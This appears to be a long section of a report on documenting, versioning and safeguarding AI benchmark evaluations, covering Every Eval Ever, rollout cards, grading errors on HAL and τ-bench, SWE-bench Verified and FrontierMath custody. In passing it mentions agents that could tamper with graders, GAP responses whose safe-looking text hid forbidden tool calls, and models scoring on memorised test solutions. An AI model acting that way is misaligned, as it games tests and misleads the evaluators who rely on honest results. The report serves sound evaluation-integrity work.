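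A hosted service may also route each request to one of several models, for instance by sending questions that look easy to a cheaper one. The score then reflects a mixture of models. If the record gives only the product's name, readers may credit one model with another's answers, and a repeat of the test may get a different mixture. The evaluator should save the model identifier returned with each answer, or enter "unknown" if the service doesn't supply one.

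A benchmark's name doesn't specify which questions a model was given. *Every Eval Ever* reran three models on fourteen tests from HELM, an evaluation framework developed at Stanford, and compared individual scores with the official records. On one test, the two runs had used different examples despite following the same recipe, because a data-processing tool had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official answers from the model Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new answers scored slightly above zero. The researchers could find both problems because they had the individual records as well as the averages.

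The number of attempts can affect a score more than any other setting. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>) of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. Both figures are correct, but the second may be more relevant for a dangerous capability, since a determined attacker can try again.

The record should also show which tasks the evaluator used to improve the prompts. The Network suggests using 70–80% of tasks for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score, and calls mixing the two "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". Mixing them tends to inflate the score. A developer that hopes for a low score is instead tempted to put little effort into prompts, so the record should include the settings the developer tried and discarded.

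### A shared format and places to publish it

Every Eval Ever offers a standard file format for such records and a public repository that collects them. Each file describes one evaluation run in up to five blocks.

| Block | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the evaluation; whether that was the developer, a third party or the person submitting the record; whether the score comes from a run or from a published document |
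| Model | Developer and model name; the hosted platform or local software that served it |
| Configuration | Temperature, number of samples and other settings for generating answers |
| Results | Score, metric, range, uncertainty, and whether higher or lower is better |
| Individual answers (optional) | Prompts, outputs, reference answers, scores and, for agents, tool calls |

The results block prevents some errors that are easy to miss. For example, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It equals e<sup>L/N</sup>, where L is the total prediction loss and N is the length of the text. Llama-2-7B's perplexity on one standard collection is 5.47 if N counts tokens (words or parts of words) and 8.79 if N counts whole words. If both figures were labeled only "perplexity", someone comparing them would see a difference in quality that doesn't exist.

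One row in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* gives Grok 2's accuracy on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, as 3.8%. It identifies the evaluator as Arcadia Impact, a third party, and the harness as Inspect AI version 0.3.87. The unrounded score equals 1/26, which could mean one success in 26 tasks or two in 52, so a reader also needs the number of tasks. The source block labels the evaluator as a developer or a third party, but that label alone would not show whether a developer had paid the third party.

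On 4 May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 reporting formats. IBM Research, which helped build it, gives a total of about 230,000 and estimates that reproducing the results would cost up to $370,000. Coverage is best for text-only tests of single models. The format only partly supports human votes like Arena's and tests in which several agents work together. Commercial models dominate, and five companies developed 23 of the 24 AI systems that appear most often.

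Contributors may leave most fields blank, so the repository can accept older results that would not meet a stricter standard, but a record can also enter with little more than a score. Each run gets its own identifier, and nobody can silently overwrite an accepted record.

Hugging Face, which hosts the repository, launched a simpler system called Community Evals in February 2026. It stores each score in a small text file in the `.eval_results/` folder of the model's repository. The score appears on the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* explains that any user can submit a score for any model through a pull request, a proposed change that others can discuss. The site displays the score as a community result without waiting for the model's author to approve it. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* adds that badges mark results as verified, community-provided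 or linked to a leaderboard.

Model authors can close these requests and hide results, so a model's page may not show every submitted score. The change history shows when someone added or edited a score, but readers can't see what happened during the test unless the contributor also links to logs or a fuller record. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to submit a score with a link to its full Every Eval Ever record.

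### What existing results leave out

Most published scores come with few of these details. In the Every Eval Ever repository, 98% of rows don't identify the platform that served the model. When the 31 formats are weighted equally, this field is filled in 27% of the time on average, which suggests that it is missing most often in the formats with the most rows. The same average is only 23% for temperature and 23% for maximum answer length.

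*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns these records into warnings and explanations. It combines run data from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and places each score in a hierarchy. For example, the hierarchy links a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to a particular set of problems called MATH-500, as Artificial Analysis reported it, then to one subset and one scoring rule.

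The tool checks whether the record includes the basic settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports of the score agree. It shows researchers the names of any missing fields and gives policymakers and other readers a plain sentence instead, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

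The researchers applied the tool to 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. None of the combinations involving agents included the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent's work. These findings don't independently confirm those of Every Eval Ever, because the run data come from the same repository.

Developers' own reports were the least complete. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Some settings may be missing because contributors copied a developer's scores into the repository but not the settings it had described elsewhere. The evidence therefore covers only the public record and can't prove that developers kept no better records.

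Only 1.8% of model and benchmark pairs had reports from more than one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. That threshold doesn't account for chance, which can produce a gap of this size on a test with 200 tasks. A record can pass the tool's reproducibility check without enough detail to repeat the evaluation exactly. For an ordinary question-and-answer test, the check requires only the temperature and the maximum answer length.

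### When only the scoring rule changes

A record of settings is not enough for agents, because graders can judge a long series of actions in several reasonable ways. Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card", which preserves the whole run: the task, the agent's actions, the responses it received, timing and failures. The card also states the rule behind each score and includes a "drops manifest", which lists what that score left out.

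Their audit of 50 popular repositories of evaluation and training code shows why they want failures in the record. None of the repositories displayed the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. They counted one repository twice because it handled failures in two ways, which made 51 entries. Of these, 31 dropped failed runs without a visible count, 11 included them in the score, and 9 logged them somewhere less prominent. The audit also found 37 cases in which two programs reported different success rates, costs or times for the same evidence.

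The researchers then rescored saved results under different rules, without running any model. On τ-bench, the family of customer-service tests that includes HAL's airline test, they compared a grader that checks the final database with graders that check the agent's tool calls. Scores moved by up to 16.9 percentage points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places. Neither ranking is simply wrong, because the graders measure different abilities. A grader that checks the database accepts any route to the right outcome, while one that checks tool calls may reject an unusual but successful route. Readers need to know which grader produced a ranking to tell which ability it reflects.

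The largest change, 20.9 points, was on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. The same entries passed 34.2% of the time when they only had to beat the median competitor, but 13.3% when they had to win a gold medal. Most readers would expect such different standards to give different results, but the change on SWE-bench Verified is easier to overlook. Two agents built on the same GPT-4o model were 15.6 points apart when missing answers counted as failures, and 13.3 points apart when they were excluded. One agent submitted nothing for 50 of the 500 tasks, and the other for only 4.

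The effect depends on the type of test. On GPQA, which is multiple-choice, different ways of extracting the answer changed scores by only 1 point. Full run records are therefore most valuable for agents, whose records are also the most expensive to store and the most likely to contain sensitive material.

### Official guidance

NIST, the US standards institute, has drafted guidance on the same subject. It announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. For reporting, it recommends documenting the objectives and procedure, quantifying uncertainty and qualifying any claims, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to treat reliability as an objective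 alongside accuracy.

The draft still seemed to be the current version in July 2026, when the Network cited it throughout its guidance and linked to the initial public draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft in November, but that draft covers a different kind of evaluation. Anyone citing AI 800-2 should give the version and check whether NIST has finalised it.

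NIST's voluntary draft describes good practice, whereas Every Eval Ever and rollout cards provide files for recording it. The Network's guidance comes closest to combining the two. It recommends that evaluators record the model version, provider, exact code version and settings, and keep full logs of both the tested model and any model that graded it. Evaluators should also label each log as part of a debugging, development or final run. An outsider with access to those logs could check whether a developer had relabelled an unwelcome final result as a debugging run.

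### A complete record can still be false

A developer could fill in every field and still mislead readers. Every Eval Ever's automatic checks cover a file's format and consistency, so they would accept an invented temperature setting. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that rollout cards do not prevent selective reporting.

Recording only a selected run can mislead even if every entry is true. Suppose the developer's model has an even chance of solving each of the 200 tasks. Its expected total is 100, exactly at the threshold, and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7 tasks. If the developer runs the test five times and records only the lowest result, the expected total is about 92, and nothing in the record would reveal the other four runs. The effect would usually be smaller, because results vary most between runs when the model has an even chance on every task.

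Records are useful even though evaluators can fake them, because inventing thousands of consistent log entries is harder than inventing one percentage, and published runs let outsiders find errors that the original evaluators missed. GAP, a safety test for agents, labels both what an agent writes and which tools it uses. When Masters and colleagues analysed its released data, they found 4,855 responses with safe text, of which 1,002 also contained forbidden tool calls. The text score alone would have counted those 1,002 responses as safe.

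Preregistration is a better defence against hidden runs than signatures or secure hardware, which can help show that nobody altered a record later but can't recover a run the developer never disclosed. The evaluator commits in advance to the tasks, the number of runs and the rule for combining them, so a missing run leaves a visible gap. This works only if someone outside the team can check the plan against the computing logs. The Network describes preregistration as best practice, but Reuel and colleagues found no link to one in their collection.

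### Disclosure and test security

Publishing prompts and run logs would let test questions leak into training data. If a test measures a dangerous capability, logs of successful runs may also contain instructions that nobody should publish. NIST faces the first problem in its testing programme, AITE, which Defense One (2026) describes as giving models blind data that developers are not supposed to use for training. The Network recommends that evaluators use private questions and keep full logs. They can do both because keeping the logs doesn't require them to publish everything.

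A rollout card labels a record as full, redacted, restricted, derived from a fuller record, or limited to a description, and lists what is missing and why. A reader can then tell whether the evaluator withheld a field or never recorded it, but cannot rescore the runs in either case.

In the 92-of-200 case, the developer could publish the settings, code versions, numbered task identifiers and outcome of each run, and let a named outside evaluator see the prompts and logs. The public could then see that 12 runs had crashed, which is more than the gap between the score and the threshold, without learning how to carry out the dangerous tasks.

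## Versioning benchmarks and graders, and correcting published scores

A provenance record describes a test as it was when it was run. The task authors may later correct a question, or the operator may replace the grader, while the old score stays in the table. Each score applies only to the combination of tasks, harness and grader that produced it. A column that mixes combinations therefore compares different measurements, even if every row has the same test name.

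HAL's airline test has many versions besides the modified copy used for the main leaderboard. Another page on HAL's website, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives results for the other 26. Sierra, the company that maintains the test, changed the scoring criteria of 14 airline tasks in 2026. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, many of its fixes came from outside audits, especially one by Amazon. The names are also confusing, because the release Sierra calls τ³-bench is version 1.0.0 of the τ²-bench code, as systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* explains.

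Changing the harness can remove a model's lead even when the tasks stay the same. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scores 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 66.1% when both run in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own harness. When each model runs in its developer's harness, Gemini 3 Pro drops to 66.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 rises to 69.7%. The margins of error are about 2.7 points each, so Claude's lead in the second comparison could be due to chance.

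### Four silent errors on two leaderboards

Liu looked for errors in the code that grades, prices, stores and re-grades agents' runs in HAL and τ²-bench, the successor to HAL's airline test. Re-grading means scoring saved runs again with a newer grader, without rerunning the model.

HAL publishes 380 encrypted archives of runs and a script to decrypt them. Liu opened 138 archives from three benchmarks, plus some from two others to analyze costs. To check the airline scores, Liu replayed each agent's recorded actions in a copy of the test environment and applied the benchmark's scoring rule. A second, independently written program gave the same HAL figures. For τ²-bench, Liu re-graded public run files with four versions of the grading code.

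The first error was in HAL's cost column, which lets readers weigh accuracy against price. The harness logged some model calls twice, once in a wrapper program and once in the software that contacted the provider, and then added up both entries. For example, the leaderboard listed a run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98 when it cost $74.99. Reported usage was exactly double the true amount in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. Over all the runs Liu could check, reported costs were 36.5% too high.

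The error depended on the scaffold and the provider, so some agents looked expensive only because of the path their calls took. If every cost had doubled, the agents' relative costs would have stayed the same. HAL's team had removed the duplicates from the logs it prepared for its own analysis, but not when it calculated the costs.

The second error affected accuracy. The airline test grades a run only when the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. HAL ran the same models in two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, written for this test, and the Generalist, which works on many tests. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit without triggering the grader. Only 51% of its runs were graded, compared with 98% for Tool-Calling, and HAL recorded the ungraded runs as failures.

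Liu compared the scaffolds on the 41 tasks whose reference solutions read or change the reservation database. In the published scores, the Generalist scaffold trailed the other by 13 points across the nine models run with both. When Liu graded the missing runs, the two scaffolds tied.

| Model | Tool-Calling, re-graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all runs graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
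| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

The two scaffolds tie only on average across the nine models. The Generalist leads by 10 or 11 points for two models and trails by 1 to 11 points for the other seven. With only 40 to 82 Generalist runs per model, most of the small gaps could be due to chance. The results contradict the idea that using a general-purpose agent greatly lowers scores on this test, but they don't show that the two scaffolds suit every model equally well.

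Most of the improvement came from tasks whose reference solution only looks things up. On these tasks, the benchmark passes any run that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing useful. Tool-Calling benefited from the same rule, so the comparison is fair, but both sets of scores are inflated. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rose from 28% to 33%, and the agent had made the required change in all 23 newly passing runs. Liu accepted the benchmark's rule, so the re-grade corrects for runs that the grader missed but not for faults in the tasks themselves.

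Because of the third error, the agents' records included the grader's actions. To work out the correct final database, the grader runs the reference solution in the same environment as the agent, which adds the grader's steps to the list of actions. HAL saved that list as the agent's work. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record contained the complete reference solution.

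This matters for safety because investigators use such records to see what an agent did. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass-or-fail score can hide shortcuts, scaffold problems and dangerous actions. An investigator who reads contaminated records could credit or blame an agent for steps it never took. Removing actions from the end of each record isn't enough, because some of the grader's steps are in the middle.

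The fourth problem arose when Liu re-graded old τ²-bench runs. Three sets of tasks gave very different results:

- **Banking.** Sierra had warned that a new version of the grader would make scores incomparable. The fix was sound, and none of the paired runs that Liu re-graded went from pass to fail. It still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- **Airline.** Sierra listed its changes to 14 tasks but gave no warning about comparability. The new criteria changed the result of 77 of 800 runs, some in each direction, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.
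- **Telecom.** The re-grading command failed to recognise four files from an agent that works without a simulated customer. It rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, so many replayed actions failed. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 99% to 17%. The command warned about individual actions but still printed a plausible score.

Liu expects similar errors elsewhere because many agent tests have the same parts, such as a grader that waits for a run to end. This reasoning is sound, but two leaderboards are too few to establish how common the errors are.

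### Disclosure without new numbers

Liu reported the three HAL errors to the leaderboard's team on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notes dated 5 October to the website. According to the notes, some costs include the same response twice, the Generalist's airline scores are lower bounds, and users must remove the reference actions before studying an agent's behaviour.

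The numbers beside the notes did not change. HAL had archived its code repository in July, and as of 3 November the team had not recalculated the costs or altered the run archives. Anyone who had downloaded the archives or copied a score before October would not see the notes. As of 3 November, the maintainers of the τ-bench code had not replied to Liu, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom error was still waiting for approval.

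Liu's own first report also needed a correction, which Liu posted on the public discussion page on 2 November. The report had counted a run as graded only if the grader's actions came at the end of the record, so it missed 73 Generalist runs that had them in the middle.

Readers could not have learned any of this from HAL's labels. In the March 2026 version of HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline*, every row had a tick showing that the team had reproduced the result. Repeating a test with the same faulty code repeats the fault, so such a tick is little evidence that the grader worked.

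### How a missing graded fraction misleads

In a made-up example, two agents each attempt 100 tasks, and the leaderboard counts ungraded runs as failures.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the grader | 98 | 50 |
| Runs that passed | 49 | 30 |
| Published score | 49% | 30% |
| Score if every ungraded run would have passed | 51% | 80% |

The data are not enough to determine which agent is ahead, although agent A seems far better. If *s* is the published score and *g* is the fraction of runs graded, the score with every run graded lies between *s* and *s* + (1 − *g*). That range is 2 points wide for agent A and 50 points wide for agent B.

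Dropping the ungraded runs can distort the score. It would give agent B 30 out of 50, or 60%, which assumes that the missing runs went as well as the others. For HAL's Generalist, the same calculation raises the score from 30% to about 59%, whereas Liu's re-grade gave 43%. How a run ends is often related to whether the agent succeeded, so the graded runs are not a random sample.

The formula also gives a quick check for a safety threshold. The hypothetical developer with 92 passes out of 200 would stay below its threshold of 100 even if every ungraded run had passed, as long as no more than seven runs were ungraded, which is a graded fraction of at least 96.5%.

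### Correcting the Open LLM Leaderboard

A faulty grader can also distort scores when it receives every answer. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard tested models on MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult school and university problems. Models had to end each response with a fixed sentence containing the answer. The grader extracted the answer, converted it into a mathematical expression and compared it with the reference answer.

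Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes failures in extracting, parsing and comparing answers. The grader missed answers that models put in a box instead of the required sentence. It couldn't parse many intervals and matrices, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* (2024), the user SandInTheDunes asked the leaderboard's team to check a suspiciously low mathematics score. The team replied that such models did not follow the format of the worked examples. The explanation was correct, but it did not settle whether a mathematics test should penalise a model for its formatting. Hugging Face later decided that it should not, and replaced the grader with Math-Verify.

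In February 2025 the company re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, but Qwen models more than doubled their scores and DeepSeek models almost tripled theirs, because they usually put their answers in boxes. The top four places on the overall leaderboard stayed the same, but many other models moved by 200 places or more.

This was a good correction in most respects. Hugging Face re-evaluated every model, explained the fault with examples and published the old and new top 20 side by side. But in *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a 2025 forum post, a user who could not reproduce a published figure still had to ask which harness version and settings had produced it. Hugging Face now lists the leaderboard as an archived project, so anyone who finds one of its scores in an old paper needs to know these details, including that MATH-Hard scores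 from before February 2025 came from the old grader.

### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

Some tests have too many faults to be worth repairing. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier test and the company kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) linked the test to safety decisions because the ability to complete software tasks autonomously was a key part of one risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

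Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The company had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, such as a function's name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

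The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model had struggled with them. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, so the true share could be higher. Even 16% is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Overly strict tests lower a score and memorised solutions raise it, so two large errors can offset each other and leave a believable total.

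OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which coding test the industry uses. However, it published specific examples that anyone can compare with the public tasks. It did not say whether it had reviewed any safety assessment that relied on the older scores.

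A public test can stay in use even after a company advises against it. Epoch AI still shows results for SWE-bench Verified but labels the test "Flawed". Labeling the test works better than deleting its results, because readers who find an old score can learn what is wrong with it.

### A working procedure for changes and corrections

Operators can combine the best parts of these cases into one procedure, though most of it is voluntary. Liu's checks are proposals, and the rules of Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tests from the UK AI Security Institute, bind only contributors to the collection.

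The tasks, harness and grader each need a version number, and every score should list all three. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives each test a number and a letter, such as 1-C. The number rises when a change may make results incomparable, and the letter advances when the way to run the test changes. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* also requires each changelog entry to name the test it affects. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that without version numbers, people may credit a model with an improvement that came from a change in the test.

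**Decide whether the change breaks comparability.** The table gives a default for each kind of change.

| What changed | Can old and new scores share a column? | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation or display | Yes | Nothing |
| Harness code that should not affect scores | Yes, if a trial on a few models confirms it | Keep them and record the change |
| Grader or scoring criteria | No | Re-grade saved runs |
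| Task instructions, tools or computing resources | No | Run the models again |
| Statistical method or weights | No | Recalculate from the results for each task |

Epoch AI keeps a dated list of changes to its version of SWE-bench Verified and says whether it expects each change to affect scores. When a major upgrade in February 2026 raised scores significantly, Epoch re-evaluated key models and limited its default graph to the new version. Differences between a copy of a benchmark and the original also need to be disclosed. The UK institute's copy of τ²-bench banking searches documents differently from the original, and Inspect Evals warns that the copy's results are not directly comparable with the official leaderboard.

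**Operators should publish a before-and-after table with each re-grade**, showing every model's old and new scores and ranks and listing the tasks whose results changed. Liu also recommends that re-grading software stop when too many replayed actions produce responses that differ from the recorded ones. That check would probably have caught the telecom error. Re-grading is only possible if the operator has saved what the agents produced. Terminal-Bench 3.0 saves each agent's output files and grades them in a separate environment, so its team can apply a corrected grader later. The separate environment also makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the grader.

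Leaderboards should report the graded fraction beside every score. An entry such as "30%, graded 51%" would have immediately alerted HAL's readers to the incomplete grading. For costs, Liu suggests reporting the ratio of all logged usage to usage without duplicates, since a ratio of exactly two is an obvious sign of double counting.

**Operators should keep old scores visible and marked.** τ²-bench now puts scores from its 1.x and 2.0 versions on separate tabs, with a warning not to compare them. If a result is invalid, the operator should withdraw it from the ranking and leave a dated explanation. HAL did this on 8 December 2025, when it removed the scaffold whose examples contained test tasks. The archived runs stayed available, so Liu could still examine them.

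**Attach corrections to downloadable archives.** Liu proposes adding an errata file that software can read, with the known errors, the affected records and the way to correct them. An entry for HAL's ungraded runs could look like this:

```json
{
  "affects": "TAU-bench Airline, Generalist runs with no ending event",
  "error": "stored as failures without grading",
  "effect": "published accuracy is a lower bound",
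  "correction": "replay the agent's own actions, then grade",
  "reported": "2026-09-03",
  "confirmed": "2026-10-07"
}
```

Analysis software could read this file and exclude or correct the affected runs automatically. Copies downloaded earlier would not include it, so the operator should also publish the archive under a new version number.

An operator that retires a test should publish a notice giving the date, the reasons, the last version it considers sound, and a replacement if there is one. The operator should also send the notice to anyone known to use the test for a safety threshold, because they will need a new test and a new threshold.

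### Should an operator freeze a flawed test or repair it?

Operators have good reasons to leave a test unchanged. Researchers who follow progress over several years need a fixed measure, and they can't always rerun old models, because providers withdraw some of them. Rerunning every model is also expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of HAL's 21,730 runs at about $40,000. A frozen test also gives the operator no opportunity to choose repairs that favour a particular developer.

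The cases above show that errors in a frozen test can affect some models more than others, which contradicts the usual defence that they cancel out in comparisons. Hugging Face's old grader lowered DeepSeek models' scores far more than most others', and HAL's ungraded runs lowered the scores of one scaffold. When METR (2026), a research group that estimates how long a task AI models can complete, fixed a statistical mistake, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less. The mistake had therefore made progress look faster than it was.

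A test can also change while its files stay the same. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gave each task a fixed software environment, but some tasks still relied on material from the internet. Version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, including nine affected by changes outside the benchmark. Most of the agents compared on both versions scored higher on 2.1, by up to 12.1%.

Repairs are biased because people mostly look for faults where models fail. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, and Hugging Face began its investigation because Qwen's scores were too low. Few developers complain that a grader was too generous. Liu cites earlier research that found weak tests in SWE-bench had let incorrect fixes pass. An operator that investigates only failures will correct scores upwards and miss incorrect passes, so each review should include a random sample of passes.

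It is usually best to repair the test as a new version, keep the old one available, and run several models on both. METR did this when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers both versions, and METR's January announcement compares their estimates. The estimated doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete, measured since 2023, fell from 165 days with the old version to 131 with the new one. Without the comparison, readers might have thought that progress had suddenly accelerated.

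A safety threshold makes the choice harder because a repair can move a score across it. If a corrected grader raised the hypothetical developer's score by 4.66 points, the average gain on MATH-Hard, the score would rise from 46% to just over 50% and the developer would have to add safeguards. It would then have a reason to claim that the repaired version isn't comparable with the old one and keep using the old one. To prevent this, the developer should commit before the test to applying the threshold to the corrected score whenever someone finds a grading error. If a repair changes the tasks, the old threshold may no longer fit, and someone other than the developer should approve the new one.

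## Safeguarding test sets and detecting altered results

A custodian has to keep a test's questions, run records and earlier scores intact, because without them nobody can repair the test or re-grade its results. The custodian uses access rules and contracts to control who reads private questions, since a developer that sees them in advance can train its model on them. It also has to give outsiders a way to detect altered results, since an operator may want to edit an embarrassing one. Cryptography helps mainly with this second task.

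### What a custodian has to control

A custodian should be able to list everyone who can read the questions. The list usually includes the task authors, the evaluation staff, the companies that host the files and sometimes the funder. A log should record who opened which version of the files and when, and the people named in it should not be able to edit it. Even a good log covers only the custodian's own systems, so it can't show what a contributor remembers or has copied by hand.

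Testing a model can also expose the questions to its developer, because many closed models run only on the developer's servers and evaluators have to send the questions there. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a test in which staff entered private mathematics problems into the web apps of OpenAI, Google and xAI because the models were not yet available any other way.

Evaluators can choose who hosts an open-weight model. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the group ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on a service called Fireworks "for data security", but Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI scored only a random sample of 100 problems from the lower tiers, which widened the margin of error.

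The developer of a closed model can promise not to store or read the prompts, but an evaluator can't check from outside whether it keeps that promise. It is safest to treat a question as known to a developer from the day it first reaches that developer's servers, and to record the date. The developer doesn't have the answer at that point, but it can work it out or pay an expert to.

### FrontierMath and its funder

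FrontierMath is the best-documented case of disputed custody. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, with original problems by more than 60 mathematicians. It had the mathematicians sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or work on them in shared online editors. Many did not know that an AI company was paying for the work and would receive most of the problems.

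OpenAI's support for FrontierMath became public on 20 December 2024, when a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged it in a footnote. OpenAI announced its o3 model the same day. The Decoder reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved no more than 2%. OpenAI had run the o3 test itself, on a set of 180 problems. Epoch AI took no part and later used a different set of 290.

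A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then complained that Epoch AI had misled contributors. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had prevented the group from disclosing OpenAI's funding or access to the data until around o3's launch, and that the group should have negotiated harder. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems. Several commenters found this inadequate even if OpenAI kept its word. A company that can run a test as often as it likes can use the scores to choose between versions of a model during development, which improves the result without training on the questions.

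Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to both the problems and their solutions, apart from a held-out set.
- For the held-out set of 50 problems, OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising this set.
- Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
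- It had also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before o3's.

The contract had not prevented Epoch AI from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have done so systematically. It promised that in future it would disclose funding and data access from the start. It has since disclosed, for example, that xAI paid for a test of Grok 4, and it published the model's score of 2% on the hardest problems.

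The held-out set was the main safeguard, but Epoch AI's staff had described it inconsistently. In his reply, Besiroglu mentioned a set that OpenAI had not seen, while the group's lead mathematician wrote that the team was still developing one. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would own and see even the held-out problem statements. Withholding solutions stops a developer from copying them, but it protects the test less than withholding the problems.

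Epoch AI used a stronger arrangement for Tier 4, a later set of research-level problems. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds both problems and solutions for the other 20. Across two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). If access had helped a great deal, the model should have solved a larger share of the problems OpenAI had. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the result is not evidence about o3's score in 2024.

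Secrecy also made it harder to find mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, released on 12 June 2026, reports a higher final count, with errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

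Outsiders could check only the 12 problems that Epoch AI had made public, so secrecy probably delayed the corrections. But mistakes can also persist in public problems. Epoch AI fixed a wording mistake in one of them only in January 2026, after several models had correctly answered the question as written.

Some tests avoid the custody problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can verify, so there is no answer key to leak. A related Epoch AI set has 68 problems written in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check, though Epoch AI warns that the Lean versions could contain errors. This approach works only where a program can recognise a correct answer, which is rarely true of tests for dangerous capabilities.

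### Papers With Code and the need for a successor

Questions and results can also disappear when the site hosting them closes. Papers With Code hosted more than half of the leaderboards in Zhao and colleagues' survey. Its owner, Meta, closed it on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. Codesota is trying to replace the site, so it has an interest in emphasising the loss, but Coursera also reports the July closure.

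The scores survived. Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) points to a final public copy on GitHub, which nobody updates any more. Users lost the live tables, the interface that other software used to retrieve results, and a place to report mistakes. Anyone who now finds a wrong score in the archive can correct only their own copy.

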